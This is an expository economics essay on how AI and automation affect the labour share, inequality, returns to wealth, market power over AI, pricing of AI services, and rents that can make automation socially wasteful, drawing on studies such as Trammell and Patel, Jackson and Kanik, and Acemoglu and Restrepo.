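The labour share is a rough guide to how far an economy has moved towards Ada's island. Economists often put the American labour share at about 60%, or at two-thirds in older accounts. Trammell and Patel cite a capital share as high as 44% for businesses outside farming, which leaves 56% for labour.

Estimates of labour's share of income differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate that counts only employees' pay and benefits leaves out what self-employed people earn. A plumber who owns a van and tools earns a single income from both labour and capital, and statisticians must decide how to divide it. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributed about a third of the fall in the official measure to how statisticians divide such income.

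The treatment of research and software matters even more. Suppose a firm pays wages of 60, including to its researchers, and its recorded output is 100. If statisticians start to count 5 of research as an investment the firm produced for itself, recorded output rises to 105 and the labour share falls from 60% to 57%, although nobody's pay has changed. American statisticians made such changes in 1999 and 2013 and applied them to earlier years. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this treatment accounts for the whole long-run decline. Imas likewise told Patel about research that finds no fall when the accounting stays constant.

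But the research spending is real, and the owners of the research do receive the income it later produces, so the dispute is partly about what the labour share should measure. A fall in the labour share also wouldn't prove that automation caused it, because higher monopoly profits would lower the share too.

### Whether the share will collapse

Trammell and Patel expect a much larger fall once AI and robots can do nearly all work. Their argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, which measures how readily firms switch from one to the other when relative prices change. In a standard model with a constant σ:

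capital income ÷ labour income = *c* × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where *c* is a constant. If σ is below 1, extra capital soon runs short of people to use it. Its return falls so fast that the owners' share of income shrinks. If σ is above 1, extra machines remain useful without extra people and the owners' share grows. The table shows what happens to a labour share of 60% in each case.

| Capital per worker | Labour share if σ = 0.5 | Labour share if σ = 2 |
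|---|---|---|
| As now | 60% | 60% |
| Doubled | 75% | 51% |
| Multiplied by 100 | 99% | 13% |

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that σ had long been above 1, so inequality kept rising as the rich accumulated capital. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not readily replace labour in the United States. But they expect Piketty's assumption to become true when machines no longer need workers to operate them.

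Income would then follow wealth, which is distributed far less equally than income is today. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth and probably over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Unless governments redistribute heavily, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising after full automation, because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

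They also note that wages could still be very high. If output per person grew a hundredfold while the labour share fell from 60% to 5%, the average worker would earn about eight times as much. A collapsing labour share makes workers poorer relative to the owners of capital, but whether it makes them poor in absolute terms depends on how fast the economy grows.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income may rise but doubts that it will reach 100%. That would require either that machines be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or that capital grow without limit relative to labour. Unlimited growth requires the return on one more machine, after depreciation, to stay above what savers demand, however many machines already exist. If savers want 3% a year and AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, new machines must keep earning more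 than 33% a year. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

This condition is demanding, but less absurd than it sounds. A robot would meet it if its output could cover its replacement cost in under three years, and if copies of it could keep doing the same without running short of energy, land or buyers. Rapid obsolescence both hinders and helps accumulation. When next year's machine is cheaper, the owner of this year's machine loses money, but the same savings buy more machines.

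### Work that people value because a person does it

The formula for income shares treats everything the economy produces as a single good, so it leaves out what Trammell calls "human-intrinsic" goods, which lose some of their value if a machine makes them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* discusses the usual argument that machines able to do all our work will collectively earn more than we do, much as the world's non-Italians earn more than its Italians. Trammell accepts that this argument overlooks human-intrinsic goods. If people soon tire of machine-made goods, they may spend most of their money on human-intrinsic goods such as ballet, and labour would then receive most of the income even though machines produce almost everything else.

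Trammell still expects the labour share to fall, because inventors keep creating new machine-made goods. In the interview with Patel, he imagined an economist in Mongolia around 1400 predicting the effects of automation. The economist might expect people to get all the yurts, horses and yogurt they wanted and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

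Imas, who works at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks performers are a misleading example. *What will be scarce?* describes a much larger "relational sector" that includes education, health care, hospitality and therapy, and that Imas says already employs nearly 50 million people in the United States. AI might take over a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, for example, while patients still pay to hear the result from a person. As automation makes other goods cheaper, people have more to spend on such services. Imas predicts that human work will remain a substantial part of the economy, but not that the labour share will rise.

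Some of Imas's evidence comes from an experiment with an art print. Participants bid real money under rules that encouraged them to bid what the print was worth to them. Each group learned whether a person or an AI system had made the print and whether there was one copy or 500. Being the only copy raised the value of the human-made print by 44% and that of the AI-made print by 21%. Imas infers that people value a connection with the artist and that AI involvement weakens it. When he described the experiment to Patel, he said the number of copies made no difference for the AI print, which is a stronger claim than the 21% result supports.

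The experiment is better evidence about art and exclusivity than about nursing or teaching, and a study of creative writing points the other way. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 participants assess a short story and measured how much they would pay for it. Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025) reports that participants who knew AI had written the story found it less authentic and evocative. Yet they gave up as much of their participation payment to read the ending as the other group did, although 40% of participants said they would pay less for AI work. What people say about human work is therefore a poor guide to what they will pay for it. Perhaps people want to know how a story ends whoever wrote it, but buy a print partly to own something special.

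Trammell and Imas also argued about what rich people's spending shows. Imas pointed out that today's rich can buy almost any machine-made product and still spend heavily on personal service, handmade goods and other people's attention. Trammell replied that this shows only what rich people buy from today's range of products. People with middle incomes now may spend less on human-intrinsic goods than the medieval rich did, because they have so many other things to buy. Trammell and Imas agree that new products will appear, but disagree about what share of people's spending will go to them. Imas told Patel that economists can't settle this because they lack data on how much people will pay to keep a person involved in each kind of service.

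Even a large relational sector would not guarantee good pay. If millions of displaced workers looked for jobs in care and hospitality, their competition would hold down wages there.

### Returns to wealth

Automation can also increase inequality by raising the return each owner earns, an effect Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) studied in *Uneven Growth*. In the usual textbook model, savers supply as much capital as firms want at a fixed long-run return. If automation raises the return above that level, people save more until it falls back, and workers eventually receive the gains as higher wages. Albrecht's calculation uses the same assumption about savers.

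In Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's model, fortunes do not last forever. A person accumulates wealth until a shock, such as death or a reckless heir, wipes it out and someone starts again from nothing. Because these shocks keep destroying fortunes, savers supply more capital only if they earn a permanently higher return. In the simplest version, where everyone earns the same wage and the economy has settled down:

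*r* = ρ + θ*ps*

Here *r* is the return on wealth, ρ is people's impatience, θ is their reluctance to postpone consumption, *p* is the yearly chance of a shock, and *s* is capital's share of income after depreciation. If *p* is zero, the equation gives the textbook result that *r* always returns to ρ.

Suppose ρ is 3%, θ is 2 and *p* is 4%. With a capital share *s* of 25%, the return is 5%. If automation raises the capital share to 50%, the return rises to 7%, and a surviving fortune grows twice as fast. The richest fraction *q* of people receive *q*^(1 − *s*) of all income, so the top 1%'s share rises from about 3% to 10%. Their actual share is already higher than 3%, partly because actual wages are unequal.

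Wages can stagnate even as total output rises, because a larger part of the gain goes to the owners of capital. This mechanism involves no waste. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo report that returns on productive capital have risen over recent decades while returns on safe assets have fallen, which is consistent with their account but could have other causes.

### When automation removes the first step of a career

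People other than owners can also gain at the expense of later workers. Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, studied an economy in which young people must do junior jobs before senior ones. Each worker lives for two periods and chooses between a "modern" career, which rewards experience, and a "traditional" one, which does not. All markets are competitive, and people can borrow freely against their future pay. Machines can replace junior workers but not senior ones, so the cost of a machine limits how much junior workers can earn.

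A numerical version of the model shows how this can lower output. Suppose a worker could earn 40,000 a year throughout a traditional career, or 30,000 as a junior and 60,000 as a senior in a modern one. Money lent in the first half of a career doubles with interest by the second half, so she values later pay at half as much. Both careers are then worth 60,000 to her (40,000 + 20,000 or 30,000 + 30,000), and she might choose either.

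A machine now does junior work for 4% less, so junior pay falls to 28,800. Under the model's production formula, senior pay rises to about 61,200 because the junior work that supports senior workers is cheaper. The modern career is now worth only 59,400 to her, so she chooses the traditional one. Her yearly pay over the two halves of her career adds up to 80,000 instead of 90,000, and because markets are competitive, this pay matches what she produces. The economy has lost an experienced worker for a very small saving.

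Asriyan and colleagues prove that when the cost saving is small enough, this kind of automation always lowers long-run output. It also leaves later workers in modern careers worse off, and possibly everyone in later generations. Output rises at first, while the economy still has the senior workers it trained before automation, and falls once they retire. A large enough cost saving outweighs this effect and raises output. Automating senior work has the opposite effect, because it makes the early years of a career relatively more rewarding.

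The transition is nevertheless Pareto efficient. Workers who were already senior when the machine arrived receive the higher senior pay but never took the cut in junior pay. Any policy that prevents the later fall in output must make these workers or someone else worse off. As in Samuelson's version of Ricardo's argument, an efficient economy can end up producing less.

Asriyan and colleagues applied the model to industrial robots in the United States, treating work outside the market as the traditional career. They estimated that robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones. In the model, robots that cut costs by 30% raise total output by about 2.6%, compared with 3.5% if workers ignored the timing of their pay. Labour force participation in the model falls by 4.5 percentage points. The actual share of men aged 20 to 59 outside the labour force rose from 10.4% in 1980 to 15.0%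 in 2019.

Census data from 1970 to 2020 fit the mechanism. Industries where robots threatened mainly junior tasks lost more jobs than others with the same overall exposure. A one-standard-deviation increase in this bias toward junior tasks was associated with about 10% lower employment. Workers in these industries also became older on average, and pay rose more steeply over a career. Other differences between the industries could explain part of this pattern. Asriyan and colleagues describe their economy-wide estimates as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

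### When concentrated ownership becomes wasteful

None of these models shows that concentrated ownership is inefficient in itself. On the island, the machines bake 1,000 loaves whether Ada owns them all or shares them with Ben. Trammell and Patel argue that concentration can even be efficient if large investors earn higher returns because of economies of scale. A rich fund can afford better managers and invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Those companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. If contracts cost nothing to write and enforce, small savers would hand their money to large investors in return for a share of the proceeds.

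Concentrated ownership is inefficient only if it causes some further problem, and several such problems violate an assumption of the first welfare theorem. An owner who controls enough machines can raise prices by restricting output. People without wealth may be unable to borrow to train or start a firm, so their abilities go unused. If owners spend little, demand may be too low.

Wealth can also buy political influence. Owners may then use lobbyists and lawyers to win subsidies or keep out competitors, which uses up resources without adding to output. Trammell and Patel worry that a small elite with a robotic army would no longer need popular support.

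Poverty can also provoke conflict. In the Swing riots of 1830, English farm labourers who had lost their winter work to threshing machines destroyed machines and burned buildings. AI Frontiers attributes the unrest partly to the labourers' lack of land and votes, and notes that the riots increased pressure for the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote to much of the middle class. Such conflict wastes both the machines that are destroyed and the labour spent guarding machines.

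Finally, people may care about poverty or inequality itself. If many rich people would like Ben to survive, each gains when another feeds him, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay. Ben may then starve even though they would all prefer that everyone contribute a little. In that case, his death is inefficient by the economist's definition.

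## Market power over AI

The efficiency argument assumes that nobody is large enough to influence a price. When one company controls enough machines to do so, the result is too little automation, rather than the excess people usually worry about, and people go on doing work that a machine could do more cheaply.

### How a single seller holds back automation

Suppose seven translation agencies each employ one translator. The translators earn 100, 90, 80, 70, 60, 50 and 40 a day, and each could produce just as much in another job. One company owns machines that can each do a translator's daily work at a cost of 30. An agency rents a machine if the rent is no higher than its translator's wage. Whenever an agency switches, society gains what the translator produces in her new job, minus 30.

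| Daily rent | Agencies that switch | Owner's profit | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 90 | 2 | 120 | 130 |
| 80 | 3 | 150 | 180 |
| 70 | 4 | 160 | 220 |
| 60 | 5 | 150 | 250 |
| 50 | 6 | 120 | 270 |
| 40 | 7 | 70 | 280 |
| 30 | 7 | 0 | 280 |

Competition between several owners would push the rent down to 30, and all seven agencies would switch. A single owner charges 70 and serves only four. Cutting the rent to 60 would bring in a fifth customer and 30 in profit, but the owner would lose 40 because the first four would each pay 10 less. So the rent stays at 70, and three translators stay where they are. They could produce 150 elsewhere, and the machines to replace them would use up only 90, so society loses 60 a day.

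The loss comes from the three rentals that don't happen. The owner's profit of 160 is income for someone, so it is not itself a loss. If the owner knew every translator's wage and could charge each agency exactly that much, all seven would switch, society would gain the full 280, and the owner would keep all of it. A high rent can do some good if translators earn more than they could produce elsewhere, because it discourages some wasteful switching.

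The economist Abba Lerner summarised the owner's choice in a rule in 1934:

(*P* − *MC*) ÷ *P* = 1 ÷ ε

Here *P* is the price, *MC* is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 3, the price is one and a half times *MC*. A seller with many close rivals loses many customers if it raises its price, so ε is large and the price stays near *MC*.

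### An economy in which workers build AI

Jackson and Kanik follow the effects of such a markup through a whole economy. Of the three kinds of workers in their model, the replaceable ones (*S*) and the builders of AI (*C*), such as software architects, can work in either sector, while the others (*F*) only make final goods. With a subscript 1 for people working in the AI sector and 2 for people making final goods, the two production functions are:

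- AI: *X* = *A* × *S₁*^*a* × *C₁*^(1 − *a*)
- final goods: *Y* = *B* × (*S₂* + *X*)^*s* × *C₂*^*c* × *F*^*f*, where *s* + *c* + *f* = 1

*A* is the productivity of the AI sector and *B* is that of the rest of the economy. The bracket in the second line adds AI to replaceable workers, so one unit of AI does the same work as one replaceable worker.

Once *A* passes the threshold at which AI is worth using, builders and some replaceable workers move into the AI sector. The transition ends at an upper threshold, when no replaceable worker is left making final goods. In one of Jackson and Kanik's examples, with groups of equal size, the thresholds are 2 and about 3.5. If only builders can make AI (*a* = 0), the transition never ends.

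The replaceable workers' wage falls with the price of AI until the transition ends, then rises with output again. The other workers' wage rises at the same rate as output. Builders do best because both sectors compete for them.

The pay gap between builders and replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is and how people make it. When *a* = 0, a builder earns *A* times as much as a replaceable worker. Retraining therefore moves people into better-paid work without narrowing the gap. For example, turning translators into software architects lowers architects' pay, which makes AI cheaper, and cheaper AI lowers the remaining translators' pay in proportion. If AI can also replace people in building AI, the gap widens without limit.

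To analyze monopoly, Jackson and Kanik drop the third group from their model. The table shows the simplest case, in which only builders make AI, the two groups are equally large, and each earns 100 before AI arrives.

| | Replaceable workers | Builders | AI company's profit | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| *A* = 4, competition | 50 | 200 | 0 | 250 |
| *A* = 4, monopoly | 69 | 144 | 24 | 237 |
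| *A* = 9, competition | 33 | 300 | 0 | 333 |
| *A* = 9, monopoly | 54 | 186 | 59 | 299 |

The monopolist starts selling AI at the same threshold as competitive firms, but sells less of it at a higher price. Replaceable workers lose less because the price of AI sets their wage, while builders gain less because the monopolist hires fewer of them. Total output is 5% lower than under competition when *A* is 4 and 10% lower when *A* is 9.

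Monopoly is therefore an inefficient way to protect replaceable workers. At *A* = 4, a competitive economy could give them the same 69 through a transfer and still leave builders with 181, compared with 144 under monopoly.

### Taxing builders and taxing profit

Jackson and Kanik then calculate the tax on builders that would compensate replaceable workers. The rate depends on the goal. One goal is to keep replaceable workers at their old level of consumption. A more generous one is for everyone's income to grow by the same percentage. For the competitive economy in the table, the rates are:

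| AI productivity | Tax that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax that gives both groups equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 19% | 47% |

The first rate rises and then falls. Replaceable workers' losses grow quickly at first but can never exceed 100, while builders' pay keeps growing, so a smaller share of that pay eventually covers the losses. The second rate keeps rising because the gap between the two groups keeps widening.

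Under monopoly, the AI company's profit is too small early in the transition to cover replaceable workers' losses. When *A* is 2, these workers have lost 16 and the company earns only 6. When *A* is 4, they have lost 31 and it earns 24. Profit exceeds the loss only above a productivity of about 5.9. Just above the threshold, the company earns a small margin on a small quantity, so profit grows with the square of the advance in productivity, while the loss of wages grows in proportion to it. Until profit catches up, the government must tax builders as well.

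These taxes don't reduce output in the model because everyone works a fixed amount whatever the tax rate, and displaced workers find new jobs immediately. Actual builders might work less or move abroad. Jackson and Kanik also think "builders" should include the owners of any scarce input into AI, such as chips, energy or land, and taxing these inputs could discourage people from producing more of them.

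### When the seller is abroad

Who receives the profit matters more when a country buys its AI from abroad. In the earlier example, the translator earns 100 and could move to a job worth 60, and the machine costs 30 to run. If a foreign company is the only seller and charges 95, the agency's customers gain 5 and the translator loses 40, so the country is 35 worse off. The foreign company makes 65, so the world still gains 30.

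Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, build a model around this possibility. Firms that adopt AI stop employing unskilled workers altogether. These workers crowd into the rest of the economy, where their pay falls as their numbers grow. The foreign seller charges a usage fee for each unit of AI and an access fee for each firm. The usage fee raises costs. The access fee discourages firms from entering the market, so consumers have fewer products to choose from. The effect on the country's real income is:

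income with AI ÷ income without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (*F* ÷ (*F* + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (money income with AI ÷ money income without AI)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the industry using AI, *F* is a licence fee each firm pays at home, φ is the access fee, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between products. Suppose α is one half, σ is 3, the access fee is a quarter of the licence fee, AI cuts unit costs by 7%, and money income stays the same. Lower costs multiply real income by 1.037 and the loss of variety multiplies it by 0.946, so the country ends up about 2% poorer.

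No single firm has a reason to prevent this. Each compares the seller's fees with its own wage bill and ignores both the wages it pushes down elsewhere and the money that leaves the country. The seller typically raises its fees until AI is barely worth adopting. If a government caps only one fee, the seller will raise the other.

Athey and Scott Morton disagree with Jackson and Kanik about how a high AI price affects displaced workers. In Jackson and Kanik's model it helps them, because their wage equals the price of AI. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, adoption is all or nothing, so a slightly higher fee brings no jobs back and only makes goods more expensive. Displaced workers can then lose when AI arrives and again when its seller raises the price. Jackson and Kanik's model fits better when firms are still choosing between people and AI, as in a call centre that adds or removes human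 agents every month, and Athey and Scott Morton's fits better once they have stopped, as in a firm that has closed its translation department.

Athey and Scott Morton suggest that a foreign seller may also stand in for a domestic one whose profits are not widely shared. This works for analyzing the distribution of income but less well for analyzing efficiency, because profits that go to a few domestic shareholders are still part of the country's income.

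### How a socially minded company would price AI

Some leading AI companies say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as their shareholders. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, work out what such a company should charge if it were the only seller of an AI that can do a particular job. (Restrepo sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.) They change Lerner's rule to:

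(*P* − *MC*) ÷ *P* = *M* ÷ ε

For a company that cares only about profit, *M* is 1. Concern for the total gain to society lowers *M* towards 0, where the price equals cost. Concern for poorer workers raises *M* if the AI replaces people with low incomes and lowers *M* if the AI replaces people with high incomes. Wanting to avoid disrupting the labour market raises *M*, possibly above 1, though this motive weakens as workers move to other jobs.

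Lehr and Restrepo applied the formula to 525 American occupations, assuming that AI does each job at half the cost of a worker. If a worker costs 100 and the AI costs 50, a profit-maximising company at first adds a markup of about 32% and charges 66. It raises the price to 75 as workers leave the occupation and compete with it less. A company that values two dollars of benefit to society as much as one dollar of its own profit would add a markup of about 15% at first and 20% in the long run. A company that cares only about profit and labour-market stability would start above the profit-maximising price.

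Concern about distribution makes little difference to the markup on AI. Cashiers have some of the lowest-paid jobs in the United States, but the average cashier lives in a household at the 42nd percentile of income, so protecting cashiers' wages is a poor way to help the poorest households, many of which have no wages to protect. Even when Lehr and Restrepo made the company's concern for the poor ten times stronger, the markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers rose by only about one percentage point.

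They conclude that an AI monopolist can help society most by not using its market power, except perhaps in the first few years. They oppose taxing AI to protect workers for the same reason. When a monopolist has already raised the price above cost, a tax prevents sales that would have brought large gains. If the price starts at cost, a tax does little harm because the first sales it prevents were barely worthwhile.

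This argument weakens as the seller's monopoly power declines. When several sellers compete, the price is already close to cost, and the case for slowing AI down to protect workers is stronger again. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that a government that weighs stability as heavily as welfare would add 7% to the cost of AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than 1% for the highest-paid, and would let both fall to zero over time.

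### Competition among AI producers

In *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) assume that many AI producers sell slightly different products, each priced 50% above its running cost. New producers enter until this margin only just covers the cost of entry, so no producer earns more than it needs to stay in business.

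The paper mainly studies how AI affects competition among the firms that use it. Adopting AI has a fixed cost, so large firms adopt first and take customers from small ones. Later, as AI becomes cheaper or easier to adopt, smaller firms follow and win some customers back. In the model, the largest firms' share of sales peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 found that about 18% of American firms used AI, so Firooz and colleagues expect concentration to fall.

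They find some support in job advertisements that ask for AI skills. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm's share of sales grew about 8 percentage points more in industries where the share of such advertisements grew one standard deviation more than elsewhere. Between 2019 and 2025, the difference nearly disappeared. But markups grew faster in AI-intensive industries in both periods, which suggests that firms whose costs fall because of AI do not pass all of the savings on to buyers.

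The prediction about concentration is fragile. Adoption is 15% in the calibrated model, almost exactly at the peak, and other surveys report much higher rates than the Census Bureau's. The sales figures come from a database of listed companies that omits most of the small firms whose entry is supposed to reduce concentration. The policy result agrees in direction with the seven agencies. Because firms with market power produce too little, a subsidy of about 3% on the revenue of firms that use AI makes people better off by the equivalent of 0.35% of their consumption.

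### Prices, margins and rivals in 2026

Even with market power, innovators have usually kept little of the value they create. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured only about 2% of the gains from innovation in the United States between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest reached consumers as lower prices. This estimate is an average over many industries, so we can't infer from it how much the sellers of one unusually powerful technology could keep.

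AI prices have fallen. The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark falls about 13-fold a year. The speed varies greatly between benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier Epoch AI range of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another study that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

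However, falling prices are weak evidence of competition. By Lerner's rule, a monopolist facing a price elasticity of demand of 3 always charges 1.5 times its marginal cost. If that cost falls 13-fold, the price does too, but it remains 50% above the competitive level.

The time it takes buyers to get an alternative is a more informative measure of market power. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that anyone can download and run on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. A company can therefore charge a high price for a new capability for up to about a year before its customers have a cheap alternative. This limits the damage from any one monopoly, but the newest models are also the first that can automate some tasks.

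Competition between models doesn't help much if one company controls something they all need. Athey and Scott Morton point to Nvidia's dominance in advanced chips and to the owners of operating systems and office software, who can decide which AI products reach customers. Nvidia reported a gross margin of about 75% for its 2025 financial year, so its products sold for roughly four times what they cost to make.

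AI developers' margins are harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts revenue per employee in May 2026 at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than any technology company among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. But AI companies spend mostly on computing, not staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

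A large gap between an AI company's price and its running cost may be monopoly profit, or it may pay for building and equipping data centres, so it is uncertain which costs to count when judging market power. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and then $0.9 billion a year to operate. If it lasted five years, a price that covered only the operating cost would recover about a tenth of the total.

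AI that sets prices can also weaken competition in markets for other goods. Calvano and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, even though they had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. When one undercut the others, the rest cut their prices for a while and then raised them again, which made undercutting unprofitable. Assad and colleagues found signs of this among German petrol stations. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. Firooz and colleagues cite newer evidence that links AI pricing to higher markups, especially at large firms. If such software becomes common, a firm that saves money by automating will face less pressure to pass the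 saving on to its customers.

### Profit as the price of invention

The usual defence of market power is that somebody has to pay for inventing the machine. Suppose inventing the translation machine cost the equivalent of 150 a day. The single owner's profit of 160 covers this, and society gains 70 after paying for the invention (220 − 150). If a regulator had promised to hold the rent at 30, nobody would have invented the machine and society would have gained nothing. Society then has to accept the loss of 60 from the high rent in order to have the machine at all.

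The defence does not justify every markup. If the invention had cost only 20, a rent of 40 would have paid for it, and all seven agencies would have switched. Monopoly profit is also sometimes too small. An invention that cost 250 would be worth making, because society could gain 280 from it, but a single owner could earn only 160 and so wouldn't make it. Nordhaus's estimate suggests this is common. If innovators keep 2% of the gains, they will pass over many inventions that would have benefited everyone else.

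The opposite danger is that AI companies invest too much. A company that develops a slightly better model a few months before its rivals can take most of their customers. Its reward may then be far larger than the benefit to society of having the model a little sooner, and several companies may spend billions developing much the same model.

Jackson and Kanik leave open whether monopoly speeds up AI development enough to make up for the lost output, and Athey and Scott Morton warn that limiting profits too strictly could discourage innovation. In principle, a government could avoid this dilemma by paying for the invention and letting anyone use it for the cost of running it. But the government would then have to decide which inventions were worth paying for, while knowing much less about them than the people seeking the funding.

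## When wages overstate what labour costs society

Even when nobody has market power over machines, firms may automate too much. As the earlier translator example showed, society loses when a machine costs less than a worker's wage but more than the value of what she could produce elsewhere. Suppose the translator earns 100 a day and could move to a job where she would produce and earn 60, but the machine now costs 80 a day. The agency saves 20 by switching, and competition forces it to pass the saving on to buyers. The translator loses 40. Society is 20 a day worse off because it uses resources worth 80 to free a worker who then produces only 60.

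### Rents

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the gap between a worker's wage and what her labour costs society is a rent. Employers may pay rents because they get better effort from workers that way, because a union has bargained for them, or because licensing rules keep other workers out. Each group of workers has a base wage, and each task pays that wage times a fixed markup of 1 or more. Firms hire for a task until one more worker would add no more to output than her wage. If workers from the same group earn 60 in one job and 100 in another, moving one of them to the higher-paid job would therefore add 40 to output, so that job has too few workers even before automation.

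Automation makes the shortage worse, because firms save most by automating the tasks with the highest rents. Suppose a second translator has the same skills and the same alternative but earns 65. The machine costs 80, so it replaces only the translator who earns 100, although each translator's work costs society 60.

To estimate the effect in the United States, Acemoglu and Restrepo followed 500 groups of workers from 1980 to 2016, defined by education, age, sex, ethnicity and immigrant status. They inferred each group's task losses from how far robots, software and other machinery had lowered labour's share of income in the group's industries, and from how much routine work the group did there. Groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks.

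Relative wages fell most in the groups that lost the most tasks to automation. The pattern within groups is better evidence of rents, meaning pay above what the same workers could get elsewhere. For every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, pay fell by about 16% in the lower part of a group's pay range, but by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. If the lowest-paid members of a group earn no rents, the extra fall higher up measures the rents that disappeared. Exposed groups also moved out of jobs that pay similar people more, and out of jobs that people seldom quit. Together, the estimates imply that rents raised pay in automated jobs by 19% to 45%, with a central estimate of 35%.

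High pay isn't always a rent, because it can compensate for unpleasant work. If translation pays 100 but is so tedious that translators would just as soon take a pleasant job at 60, then the work costs society 100, and a machine that does it for 80 saves 20. Workers have no special reason to stay in such jobs, so quitting helps distinguish this kind of high pay from a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo also adjusted pay for job quality, using a survey from 1977, and one of their main estimates fell only from 37% to 28%.

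A simplified version of their calculation shows why the size of the rent matters so much. In the table, the worker's next job pays 100, and a machine does her current work for 30% less than her current wage. The last column gives the result of the full model, which also accounts for displaced workers competing for other people's tasks.

| Present wage | Machine's cost | Firm saves | Worker loses | Society gains | Part of the saving lost in the full model |
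|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 84 | 36 | 20 | 16 | 60% |
| 135 | 94.5 | 40.5 | 35 | 5.5 | 90% |
| 150 | 105 | 45 | 50 | −5 | More than all of it |

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that cost savings from automation raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of this, leaving a net productivity gain of 0.3% to 1.3%. Consumption rose by 0.45% to 1.95%. In their central case, automation raised total output by 14% but consumption by less than 0.5%, because much of the extra output went into making the machines.

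They also attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups to automation. Lost rents account for only 10 of those percentage points. The other 42 come from lower demand for the displaced workers' labour, which would also have occurred in a perfectly competitive labour market, so most of the effect on inequality reflects how the gains were distributed rather than waste. Lost rents matter more for the real wages of men without a college degree, which automation lowered by an estimated 8%. If no rents had been lost, the fall would have been 2.4%.

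In a July 2023 draft, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 60% of the rise in inequality to automation and estimated that automation had reduced productivity by 0.7% and consumption by 1%. The published version reports small gains instead. In *Study* (Dizikes, 2026), an MIT News article about the paper, Acemoglu says more generally that "you can reduce costs while reducing productivity."

Whether the net effect is positive depends heavily on the 30% cost saving, which Acemoglu and Restrepo took from research on industrial robots and applied to every industry. In the simplified version with a rent of 35%, society breaks even at a saving of 26%. At a saving of 50%, society gains nearly half of what firms save.

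The estimate may therefore be a poor guide to AI, whose price has fallen much faster than the price of robots. If the cost of the translation machine fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI estimated for AI, it would drop from 100 to 60 in about ten weeks, and the wasteful stage would then be over. However, machines keep becoming able to do new tasks, and the cost of reorganising a firm around AI may fall much more slowly than the cost of running the AI.

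Firms can also automate too much when pay is too low. Suppose an agency is the only employer of translators in a town. It pays ten of them 60 each and would have to offer 62 to attract an eleventh. If it must then pay everyone 62, the eleventh translator adds 82 to its wage bill. It will therefore prefer a machine that costs 80, even though someone would do the work for 62. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that this kind of employer power, called monopsony, encourages excessive automation much as rents do.

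### Are the rents themselves the waste?

One could object that economists should want to remove rents. Buyers pay 100 for work the translator would do for 60, and a machine that removes this rent also lowers prices.

But the agency could end the rent more cheaply by cutting the translator's pay to 60. Buyers would gain 40 and she would lose 40, and nobody would have to build or run a machine. With the machine, she still loses 40 but buyers gain only 20, because half of the rent they were paying her now covers the machine's extra cost.

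The sums above already include what existing buyers save from the lower price, but they leave out new buyers, such as someone who would pay 90 for a day's translation but not 100. If new buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 80 and 100, each extra day of translation is worth on average 10 more than it costs. Purchases would therefore have to triple before the gain to new buyers cancelled the loss of 20.

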